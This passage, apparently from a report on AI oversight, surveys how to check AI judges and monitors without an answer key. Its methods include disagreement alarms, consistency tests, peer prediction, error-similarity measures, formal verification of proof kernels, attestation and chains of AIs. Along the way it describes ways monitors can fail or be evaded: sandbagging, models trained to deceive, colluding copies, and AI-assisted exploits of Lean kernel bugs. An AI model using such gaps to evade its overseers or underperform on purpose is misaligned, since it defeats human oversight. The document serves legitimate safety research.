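Real models' errors are rarely independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Shared errors can make the judge useless or even misleading. Suppose the system answers correctly whenever the judge does, and also on half of the questions that the judge gets wrong. The system is again right 90% of the time, but the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones is now about −0.11, and the judge saves almost nothing. If a better system is right on three quarters of the judge's errors, its accuracy is 95%, but it disagrees with the judge more often, so its pass rate falls from 90% to 85%. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge like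 this ranks all systems that improve on it in this way in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

In calculations for real models on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the possible savings stayed below a factor of 2 except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the possible savings, but the factor remained below 2 for a model stronger than the judge.

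The theorem compares the system's accuracy at the task with the judge's accuracy at grading, so it doesn't apply when grading is much easier. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from 2 to 20. But a weaker judge will rarely be that accurate on an open-ended task with no rule for recognising success.

### Judges with bounded error rates

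Dorner and colleagues' limit applies when people have to learn the judge's behaviour from the same trusted grades that they use to measure the system. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, examine what happens if people know something about the error rates. If they know both rates exactly, n trusted grades and N additional verdicts are worth

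1 + (N/n) × ρ²

times as much as the trusted grades alone. In the two-option example with independent errors, 100 trusted grades and 10,000 verdicts would be worth about 1,800 trusted grades instead of 120. The saving has no upper limit because every new verdict adds information.

In practice, nobody knows the judge's rates exactly, and fixing them at slightly wrong values biases the estimate in a way that more verdicts can't correct. Shen and colleagues show that an error in f, how often the judge accepts a failed attempt, matters most when the rate being measured is low. Measuring a dangerous skill that a system rarely manages to use would therefore require a very precise value of f.

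As a compromise, Shen and colleagues use the trusted grades to restrict each error rate to a 75% credible interval (a range that has a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the data and their starting assumptions). They then find the combination of system accuracy and error rates within those ranges that best explains all the grades and verdicts. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating separate rates for each group brought the reduction to about 30%. Collecting roughly 10% and 40% more trusted grades, respectively, could give similar improvements.

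These gains are modest because the ranges come from the same small set of trusted grades. Much larger gains would require knowledge of the judge's errors that comes from another source and also holds for the new system.

### Replacing the judge

Error rates measured for one judge apply only to that judge. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as the combination of a model, its input template, the grading instructions, the method for generating its output, the program that reads the verdict, and the software that runs it all. Changing any of these creates a new judge, so people have to repeat the check, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

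Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether newer or larger judges are reliably better. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four sets of graded answers. Across both the sizes and the releases, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size brought a clear improvement, and only on two of the sets. More accurate judges were less sensitive to the order of the two answers, but the newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped them.

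Replacing the judge can also change a ranking. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare nine systems on 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. The judge that agreed most with the voters put about 34 of the 36 possible pairs of systems in the same order as they did. The judge that agreed least matched them on about 21, and guessing would match 18 on average. The votes are an imperfect answer key because only one person voted on each pair of answers.

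*EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test based on real office work, had more reassuring results. Capable judges ranked strong systems near the top and weak ones near the bottom, and their rankings differed mostly in the middle. But the scores varied by judge, and less capable judges tended to give higher ones. Changing the judge could therefore trigger or silence an alarm set at a fixed score, even if the ranking stayed the same.

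*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends running every new judge on a fixed set of items before it scores anything important. If all the scores have shifted by the same amount, people can adjust for it. If the ranking of the items has changed, they should have the new judge rescore the old answers. If the new judge can no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones, they should withhold its scores.

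The fixed set should cover each kind of task separately, because a judge with a good average can still be seriously weak at one kind. In one of Usami and colleagues' tests, a judge passed overall on 485 items but picked the better answer on only 58 of the 154 that tested precise instruction following. Usami and colleagues also gave judges pairs of identical answers, for which the only right verdict is a tie. This check needs no trusted grades, but it isn't enough by itself. With strict grading instructions, one judge correctly called all 102 identical pairs ties but chose the better of two different answers only 59% of the time.

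### Beyond the range of known answers

Calibration requires someone who knows the answers, but the examined system may be more capable than anyone available. Sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Samuel Bowman and colleagues used in 2022, lets researchers study this situation while they can still check the results. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to answer correctly with the model's help, and the researchers compare their answers with the experts' answers.

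In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, non-experts answered exam questions and questions about long texts while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did better than either the assistant alone or unaided people. The same design can measure the error rates of a monitor that is weaker than the system it examines, with the monitor replacing the non-experts and the answer key hidden until the end. But this only works on questions where experts still outperform the examined system, and that range shrinks as models improve. Anyone who applies the error rates outside that range has to assume they stay the same.

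Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes a similar problem that scientists faced with thermometers. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms, but nobody could test this without an accurate thermometer. Scientists had only two known answers to check against, the freezing and boiling points of water. Thermometers made with different liquids agreed at those points but not between them. When mercury showed 50 degrees, alcohol showed about 44 and water about 26.

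In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose between types of thermometer without relying on a theory of heat. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed when he varied details that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. This gave him a reason to reject mercury as the standard at those temperatures, but it didn't prove that air was correct, since instruments of one type could share an error. An AI judge fails a similar test if its verdict changes when the order of the answers is swapped.

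Chang also describes an error caused by extending a scale too far. In the 1780s, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. He connected his scale to Fahrenheit's at lower temperatures and assumed the relationship stayed the same at higher ones. This put the melting point of silver at about 4,700 °F instead of about 1,760 °F. Later researchers exposed the error with several other methods, such as measuring the expansion of platinum and the heat that hot metal gave off in cold water. The results of these methods were much closer to each other than to Wedgwood's.

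A monitor calibrated on weaker systems could go wrong as Wedgwood's clay did. The best evidence against this would be agreement with a different kind of measurement, such as a judge's estimates matching scores on tasks that a checker can grade. But capability may not be a single quantity like temperature, so two sound measurements could disagree because they measure different skills. Two language-model judges would also be much less independent than clay and platinum thermometers, because they may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

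## Checking a monitor when nobody knows the answers

Without an answer key, people can't count a monitor's mistakes directly, but they can compare its verdicts with another monitor's, or with its own verdicts on the same question asked in a different way. Some combinations of verdicts are possible only if at least one of them is wrong, so a short program can sometimes prove that a monitor is unreliable without any information about the subject.

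### Judges who disagree

If one judge marks an answer right and another marks it wrong, one of them has made a mistake. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this fact to build an alarm that needs no answer key and, if the arithmetic is correct, never goes off by mistake.

Suppose two judges mark the same 100 answers and give opposite verdicts on 30 of them. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those 30, so they made at least 30 errors between them, and at least one judge made 15 or more. If both judges must be more than 85% accurate, at least one has failed. The count doesn't show which one, since either judge may have made all 30 errors. The 30 errors are also only a minimum, because both judges could be wrong about all 70 answers on which they agree, for a total of 170 errors.

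In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) used a stricter requirement. Each judge had to be correct about more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones, which is harder to achieve by accepting almost everything. The judges were three language models, which marked 281 answers that Google's PaLM 2 had given to arithmetic problems.

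Mistral Large marked 27 answers as wrong, so it could meet the requirement only if fewer than 54 answers really were wrong. GPT-4 Turbo marked 47 as right, so it could meet the requirement only if fewer than 94 really were right. Together these limits allow at most 146 answers, but there were 281, so at least one of the two judges must have failed. The answer key, which the alarm didn't use, shows that both failed. Mistral Large marked 26 of the 237 wrong answers as wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo marked 21 of the 44 right answers as right.

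The third judge, Claude Haiku, met the requirement. Mistral Large had missed 89% of the wrong answers, but the alarm did not go off when it compared only these two judges. Their verdicts differed, but both judges would still have met the requirement under at least one possible answer key.

### More than two options

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the alarm to tests with any number of options. The program has no record of how often each option is correct, so it tries every possibility. With 25 questions and three options, there are 351 ways to divide the correct answers among the options. For each division, the program calculates how accurate each judge could have been, given how often the judge chose each option. The alarm goes off if no division allows every judge to meet the requirement.

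Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates this with 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which a judge decides whether the first chatbot's answer is better, the second's is better, or they tie. One judge was GPT-4, and the other was a panel of MT-Bench's creators. He says their verdicts differ so much that requiring more than 46% accuracy on each of the three options would set off the alarm.

This figure seems to be wrong. The table shows a possible answer key that fits all the published verdict counts:

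| Verdict | Times correct in this key | Panel: times chosen | Panel: correct | GPT-4: times chosen | GPT-4: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | 6 | 5 | 5 of 6 | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Second is better | 15 | 10 | 10 of 15 | 18 | 15 of 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 10 | 4 of 4 | 3 | 3 of 4 |

With this answer key, both judges are correct at least two thirds of the time on every option, so the alarm should go off only if the required accuracy is higher than that. Votes by human experts suggest that both judges did fall below 50% on at least one option, but the judges' disagreement doesn't prove it. The alarm is simple enough that a person can find such a mistake by hand.

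Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that agreement doesn't show that the judges are correct, because judges who make the same mistakes never set off the alarm. Consistency also doesn't show that the test is valid, or even that its questions have correct answers. If they don't, the alarm may go off even when nothing is wrong with the judges. He compares the method to a smoke alarm, which doesn't show what is burning or how to put it out.

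### Estimating accuracy from agreement

We can estimate the judges' accuracy from their agreement if we make a stronger assumption, that their errors are independent. This means that one judge's mistake on an item makes another's no more likely. Dawid and Skene used a method of this kind in 1979 to estimate doctors' error rates without knowing the true diagnoses.

In the simplest case, each judge is also equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Two judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are correct or both are mistaken, so their rate of agreement is

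a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which is the same as 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). Three judges give three such equations, and solving them for the first judge gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose the first judge agrees with the second on 74% of items and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first judge is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so people also need a reason to believe the judges do better than chance.

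Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues solved the more general case, in which a judge can be better at recognising right answers than wrong ones. They point out that when their solution gives impossible values, such as complex numbers, the errors were not independent.

Shared errors can also produce a plausible but wrong result. Suppose three judges are each 70% accurate. On 20% of the items, all three make the same mistake, and on the rest their errors are independent. Each pair then agrees on 82.5% of items, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 90%. Nobody could detect this overestimate from the rates of agreement alone.

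### Asking the same question twice

A single system can also contradict itself. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed using such contradictions to evaluate systems that outperform people. Even if nobody knows the right answer to a question, people may know how it should relate to the answer to another.

In chess, for instance, reflecting a position from left to right doesn't change its true value once neither side can castle. Suppose an engine gives White an expected score of 0.70 in one position and 0.55 in its mirror image. The two estimates must be off by at least 0.15 in total, so at least one is off by 0.075 or more. The examiner can work this out without being good at chess.

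Passing such a check is much weaker evidence than failing it. An engine that gives every position a score of 0.50 would be consistent but useless. Failing also doesn't show the limit of a system's ability, since a sandbagging system could contradict itself on purpose.

The same kind of check works on judges. If a judge changes its verdict when someone swaps the order of two answers, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. If the answers have a true order of quality, a judge that prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A must also be wrong about at least one pair.

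*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns these two checks into a test called SAGE. The test has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. In the easy version, the six answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are closer in quality.

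SAGE reports two figures. One is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict depends on the order. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that someone would have to change to turn all 30 into a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. A correct set of verdicts would be consistent, so the judge must have made at least that many errors. Dividing by 30 gives a minimum error rate. These are the results for four of the 13 judges:

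| Judge | Order changes the verdict, easy version | Order changes the verdict, hard version | Minimum error rate, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% | 30% |

The paper's abstract says that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but its detailed results show this only for Gemini.

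Cycles were a much smaller problem than order. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, a consistent ranking required about 4.1 changes per question. Since each pair with contradictory verdicts needs at least one change, order accounts for about 3.75 of those changes.

The true error rates may be far higher than these minimums. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would have a minimum error rate of zero, because length gives a perfectly consistent ranking. Even so, the more consistent judges in the study tended to be more accurate. Their order on SAGE had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with their order by error rate on 599 questions with known preferences. But nobody had trained these judges to do well on SAGE. If developers began selecting judges for consistency, they might get judges that apply a simple, wrong rule every time.

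Feng and colleagues suspected that a judge's standards shift from one pair of answers to the next. To test this, they had judges write down their criteria once for each question and use them for every pair. This reduced the order effect by 16% and the number of necessary changes by 11%. Panels of three different models were usually more consistent than their best member, by up to 15%. Debates between copies of one model mostly reduced consistency.

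They also tested 20 people with graduate-level training on a sample of 50 questions. Changing the order of the answers changed the verdict on 14.5% of pairs in the easy version and 33% in the hard one. The researchers take this as a sign that human judgments are an unreliable standard. But they showed the two orders to different people so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The figures include disagreement between people, so they don't show that a person is less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

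### What a judge's scores can rank

Even a perfectly consistent judge may be too generous or too strict. With an answer key, people could measure the judge's error rates and correct for them. Vossler, Xia and colleagues asked what people can conclude about the examined systems without an answer key, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of answers (*Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, 2025).

If the judge marks answers only as right or wrong, its pass rates can be used to rank the systems by accuracy, but generally not to work out how accurate each one is. For the ranking to be reliable, the judge must accept right answers more often than wrong ones and have the same error rates for every system. A more accurate system then always has a higher pass rate.

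Suppose a judge accepts 70% of one system's answers and 60% of another's. If the judge is perfect, these are the systems' accuracies. If it accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the accuracies are about 67% and 33%. The first system is better in both cases, but an alarm meant to go off above 50% accuracy should go off for both systems if the judge is perfect and only for the first if it isn't.

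With three or more grades, people may not be able to recover even the ranking. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two systems as poor (1 point), fair (2) or good (3):

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, as graded | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| System B, as graded | 32 | 30 | 38 | 2.06 |
| System A, if the judge calls a quarter of fair answers poor | 0 | 80 | 20 | 2.20 |
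| System B, if the judge calls a quarter of fair answers poor | 22 | 40 | 38 | 2.16 |

System B is better if the judge is perfect, but System A is better if the judge is too harsh on fair answers. The grades don't show which is true, and grading more answers wouldn't help. Vossler and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the ranking under a range of assumptions about the judge and reporting how much it changes. This is also a reason to prefer right-or-wrong verdicts to finer grades for a monitor with no answer key, where the task allows.

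### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict what others will answer, so no judge has to decide whether it is correct. Economists developed it to get honest reports from people when nobody can verify what they say, as with product reviews. It should favor honesty because reports of what people really observed tend to have something in common, while a made-up report gives little information about anyone else's.

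Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, which can be much weaker, acts as the monitor. To score one model's answer (the source), the method proceeds as follows:

1. It picks another model's answer as the target.
2. The monitor calculates how likely the target answer is, given only the question.
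3. The monitor reads the source answer and calculates the probability of the target answer again.
4. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
5. The method repeats this with other targets and, if there are several, other monitors, then averages the results.

Suppose the monitor initially gives the target answer a probability of 0.25. If reading the source answer raises this to 0.60, the source answer scores ln(0.60 / 0.25), or about 0.88. A misleading answer that lowers the probability to 0.10 scores about −0.92, and an empty answer that leaves it unchanged scores zero.

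A theorem supports this. If all the models and monitors start with the same beliefs about how everyone's honest answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, which means that no model can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. Models trained on different data won't start with exactly the same beliefs, but Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough models and monitors with a representative range of beliefs.

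The theorem covers the case where one model lies while the others answer honestly. If every model reversed its yes-or-no answers, a monitor that knew about the reversal could predict them just as well, and the scores would be the same. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that collusion is an unsolved problem. The problem seems especially relevant when the examined systems are copies of one model, since they might all tell the same lie without communicating.

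### Experiments with very small monitors

In their first experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then scored answers using peer prediction and trained the model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The monitor had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the model's size. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the result.

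A second experiment tested whether the method could recognise more capable models. It used a monitor with 7 billion parameters and questions from 85 fields. Average scores rose with model size across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

The third experiment used monitors of different sizes to compare honest and deceptive answers from copies of the same model. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing at telling the two apart when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became better at this as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the model was more than 100 times larger than the monitor.

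This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a simple monitor, but it is mainly about honesty. The deceptive models were told to deceive and weren't trying to get a high peer prediction score. The questions also came from existing tests with known answers, so the experiments don't show what happens when the examined system knows something that none of the other models do.

That case could be a serious problem. Suppose ten models answer a four-option question. Nine choose B, which is wrong, and the most capable one correctly chooses C. The monitor starts by giving each option a probability of 0.25. After reading an answer, it raises the probability of that option to 0.70 and lowers each of the others to 0.10. Reading C therefore lowers the probability it gives to the other nine answers, and the model that chose C scores −0.92 on average. Each model that chose B scores about 0.81,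 so the method ranks the only correct answer last.

In theory, a better-informed answer can still win by helping the monitor predict others' mistakes, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often see where other people will go wrong. But the answer has to explain the likely mistake, or the monitor must already know that most models choose B when the correct answer is C. A model with 135 million parameters will rarely know that. It may do well on ordinary questions simply because honest answers resemble each other more than invented ones do.

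Like Elo ratings, peer prediction scores depend on the other participants, so they don't show whether a system has reached a threshold. They also don't help much against sandbagging, because the method rewards good answers with higher scores, which are no incentive to a system that is deliberately underperforming.

### When models make the same mistakes

All these methods are weaker when models make the same mistakes. The disagreement alarm doesn't go off, estimates based on agreement are too high, and peer prediction rewards the shared error. It is therefore important to find out how similar different models' mistakes are.

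Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two very accurate models agree most of the time even if they have nothing else in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA. For multiple-choice questions, it is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

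The observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. The expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would show if they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and each question has k options, it is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1).

Suppose two models are each 60% accurate on four-option questions and choose the same option 70% of the time. Their expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.41, so κ is about 0.49. Suppose a second pair of models are each 90% accurate and agree 85% of the time. Their expected agreement is about 0.81, so κ is only about 0.20. The second pair agrees more often, but its mistakes are less alike.

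Goel and colleagues used this measure to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which provided an independent measure of accuracy and similarity. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the score the judge gave it, with an average correlation of 0.84.

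Part of this correlation is harmless, since a capable judge should give higher scores to accurate models, and those also tend to resemble it. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

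This undermines the assumption that a judge's error rates are the same for every system, which the ranking result for right-or-wrong scoring requires. It also adds to the risk that a judge underestimates a new kind of system, which may score lower just because its mistakes differ from the judge's.

The obvious remedy is a panel of different judges, but suitable judges may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues tested 130 models on two broad collections of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance.

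The researchers don't know what causes the trend. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different kind of neural network didn't seem to prevent it. All the models are from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed since. More recent evidence is limited, but Hossain and colleagues found correlated errors among judges in 2026, so the problem hasn't gone away.

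People could look for monitors with a low κ before relying on their agreement. But calculating κ requires questions with known answers, because the expected agreement depends on how accurate each model is. Two monitors that make different mistakes on those questions could still make the same mistakes on questions nobody can answer. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on the harder questions in their tests, which is somewhat reassuring, although those questions also had known answers.

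## Proving a monitor correct, and chains of monitors

Tests measure a monitor's performance only on the test items, and the examined system may later produce answers unlike any of them. A mathematical proof about the monitor can cover every possible answer, but so far people can write such proofs only for fairly simple programs. They have to check a more complex monitor with another monitor, which then needs checking too.

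### Why proof assistants have a small kernel

A proof assistant such as Lean is a large collection of search tools, editors and libraries. Its users can't check all of it, so designers have long tried to limit how much of it they have to trust. *50 years of proof assistants* traces this approach to Edinburgh LCF, a system from the late 1970s that made theorems a special type of data. A program could create a theorem only by applying the system's rules of inference to axioms or existing theorems. One rule, for example, derives "B" from "A" and "A implies B". The code that applied these rules was the kernel. A mistake elsewhere could prevent a user from finding a proof but couldn't produce a false theorem.

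*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, describes the resulting criterion that proof-checking programs should be as small and simple as possible. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines of code, so an expert can read all of it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a formal proof to a certificate in cryptography. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person, a search program or an AI system found it.

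Small programs can still have bugs, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two serious ones. According to a release note of 22 July (Lean, 2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, was safe from this attack.

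The second bug also got past comparator. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account of its discovery. Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and published it on 25 July. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July. The developers released a fix an hour later.

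Running several independent kernels offers some protection. Slides from Lean (2026) list kernels in three programming languages and explain that disagreements between them expose bugs that one kernel alone would miss, much like the disagreement alarm for judges. One of these kernels, nanoda, didn't have the second July bug, but it had recently had a different one. According to the release note from Lean (2026), Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs.

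This limits what independent kernels can do against a capable system. If two kernels each accept one in 1,000 faulty proofs by accident and their bugs are unrelated, about one faulty proof in a million will get past both. But a system that looks for bugs can find one in each kernel and exploit both in the same proof, so the second kernel may only double its work. A Lean proof is a sound lower bound on mathematical capability only if the examined system hasn't broken the checker, and AI systems are now helping people break it.

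### What a proof about a checker shows

To prove a checker correct, people first write a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the program should do. They then prove that the code always meets it. For a proof checker, the most important property is soundness, which means that any statement it accepts follows from the axioms. This covers every proof anyone could submit, including proofs no person could follow, so it prevents false successes in a capability test. A separate property, completeness, means that the checker accepts every valid proof, so the test doesn't miss real successes.

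In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) used Lean to prove parts of a Lean kernel correct, and found a soundness bug in the process. This approach is partly circular. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) explains that a bug in a prover could let it prove that it has no bugs. People who use prover A to show that prover B is correct still have to trust A, even if A and B are the same program.

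Verification also has a logical limit. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes how researchers verified HOL, the logic behind HOL Light, by adding an axiom that made the system stronger, so anyone who doubts HOL has to trust a stronger system instead. The proof is still useful because most bugs come from mistakes in the code, not from contradictions in the axioms.

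The code that people verify may also differ from the code that runs. *Metamath Zero* (2019) recounts that in 2006 John Harrison verified a translation of HOL Light's kernel, but that nobody had proved the translation matched the original. The language the original was written in also let a program edit the text of a theorem after proving it. Later researchers closed such gaps and extended the proofs almost down to machine code, but the result still depends on the hardware.

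*Who Watches the Watchers* gives a more recent example. In April 2026, automated testing of a program for compressed files, whose core had been proved correct in Lean, found two faults. Neither contradicted the proofs, because one was in a part of the program that the specification didn't cover and the other was in the software that runs Lean programs.

### Whether the specification is right

Suppose people prove that the factoring program accepts two numbers exactly when their product is the number to be factored. The proof would be valid, but the program would also accept 1 and 3,599 as factors of 3,599. The specification should have required both factors to be greater than 1. Proof software can't find this kind of mistake unless someone has also written down the requirement that the specification violates. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026) makes the same point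 about AI-written mathematics, where the software can accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

The specification is easy to correct here, but the capability that people care about is much harder to specify. A proof about the factoring program can't show that the examined system tried its best, that it found the factors without help, or that success indicates any danger. To prove that a system that fails a set of hacking tasks can't break into a hospital, someone would need a mathematical description of the hospital's network, its staff and every method of attack. They would also need to prove something about the examined system itself, which the simpler monitor was meant to avoid.

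Formal verification therefore helps most with the narrow part of a measurement that follows fixed rules, such as checking an answer, adding up a score or comparing it with a threshold. People still have to justify the choice of tasks and threshold by other means.

### Why a neural judge is harder to verify

Nobody can currently prove that a language model grades answers correctly, partly because there is usually no specification to prove it against. Proving that a judge accepts only good summaries, for example, would require a mathematical definition of a good summary, and anyone with a definition that a computer could apply could write a checker instead of using a language model.

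The other reason is scale. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and five inputs, and some of the proofs took hours. The researchers also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A modern judge has billions of learned numbers, and its input can be thousands of words long.

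People can still verify a program that calls the judge. For example, a short program could show the judge two answers in both orders and report a tie whenever the verdicts conflict. If the judge always gives the same reply to the same input, people can prove that the final verdict doesn't depend on the order, without knowing anything else about the judge. But the program wouldn't correct the bias of a judge that always prefers the longer answer.

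As with reports of cheating, a checker can sometimes confirm a judge's rejection. If the judge rejects a piece of software, it could supply an input that makes the software fail, and a simple program could run the software on that input. An acceptance is harder to confirm because no single input shows that software always works. This matters because a lower bound on the examined system's capability depends on the acceptances.

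### Attesting that a test took place

Verifying a checker doesn't help if a company publishes a score from a different program or model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to rule this out without making the model public. A zkSNARK is a short cryptographic proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly. Anyone can check it quickly without seeing the secret numbers used in the calculation. zkSNARKs developed from the interactive proofs of the 1980s, but the verifier no longer has to ask questions.

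The method works as follows:

1. The company calculates a hash of the model, a short code that in practice no other model will share.
2. It runs the model on the test and records the answers.
3. For each answer, it generates a proof that the model with this hash produces that answer to that question.
4. Outsiders check the proofs and calculate the score.
5. A customer can later challenge the company to prove that a particular reply came from a model with the same hash.

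The fifth step makes it harder for a company to test one model and sell another. The company can send its reply immediately and generate the proof afterwards, so customers don't have to wait.

The main drawback is the time it takes to generate the proofs. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to prove a single step of output, which is one word or part of a word. Checking the proof took 2.69 seconds. At that rate, one machine would need about 15 months to prove one-step answers to 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Later methods are much faster. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. This is still slow for a test in which an agent writes thousands of words.

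*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses special hardware instead. Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, an encrypted area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The developer uploads the model to this area, and the auditor uploads the questions and the grading program, so neither has to show its files to the other. After the test, the hardware signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the grading program. The statement goes into a public log.

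Their prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors and was about 100 times slower than a graphics processor. The paper's introduction says it cost 21.7 times as much, but the detailed results give $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor, which is about 48 times as much. The 21.7 figure leaves out the extra cost of the protected environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to reduce the overhead to about five times.

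The model also had to be compressed because of memory limits. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on a graphics processor. The attested score is accurate for the model in the protected area, but it probably understates what the original could do. Users also have to trust the maker of the hardware. Running the test on several makers' hardware would help with this but give attackers more places to steal the model from.

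Attestation would let outsiders verify the perplexity values that OpenAI wants to use for common thresholds. OpenAI could prove a particular model's perplexity on a particular text without releasing the model.

South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". It doesn't show that the company used good prompts, that the model had never seen the questions, or that the model wasn't sandbagging. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could test its model badly and publish a valid attestation of the low score. Regulators could reduce this problem by specifying the prompts, tools and number of attempts in advance, since the attestation can cover these.

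### Armstrong's chain of AIs

If a monitor is too complex to verify, people can try using other AI systems to check it. Armstrong (2008), in *Chaining God*, proposed controlling a superhuman AI through a chain of AIs, each less intelligent than the one above it. People would understand and trust the least intelligent AI, which would decide whether the next one was trustworthy, and so on up the chain. The most advanced AI would work out the consequences of different moral systems, and people would decide whether those consequences were acceptable. Armstrong thought people were very bad at predicting such consequences but good at judging them.

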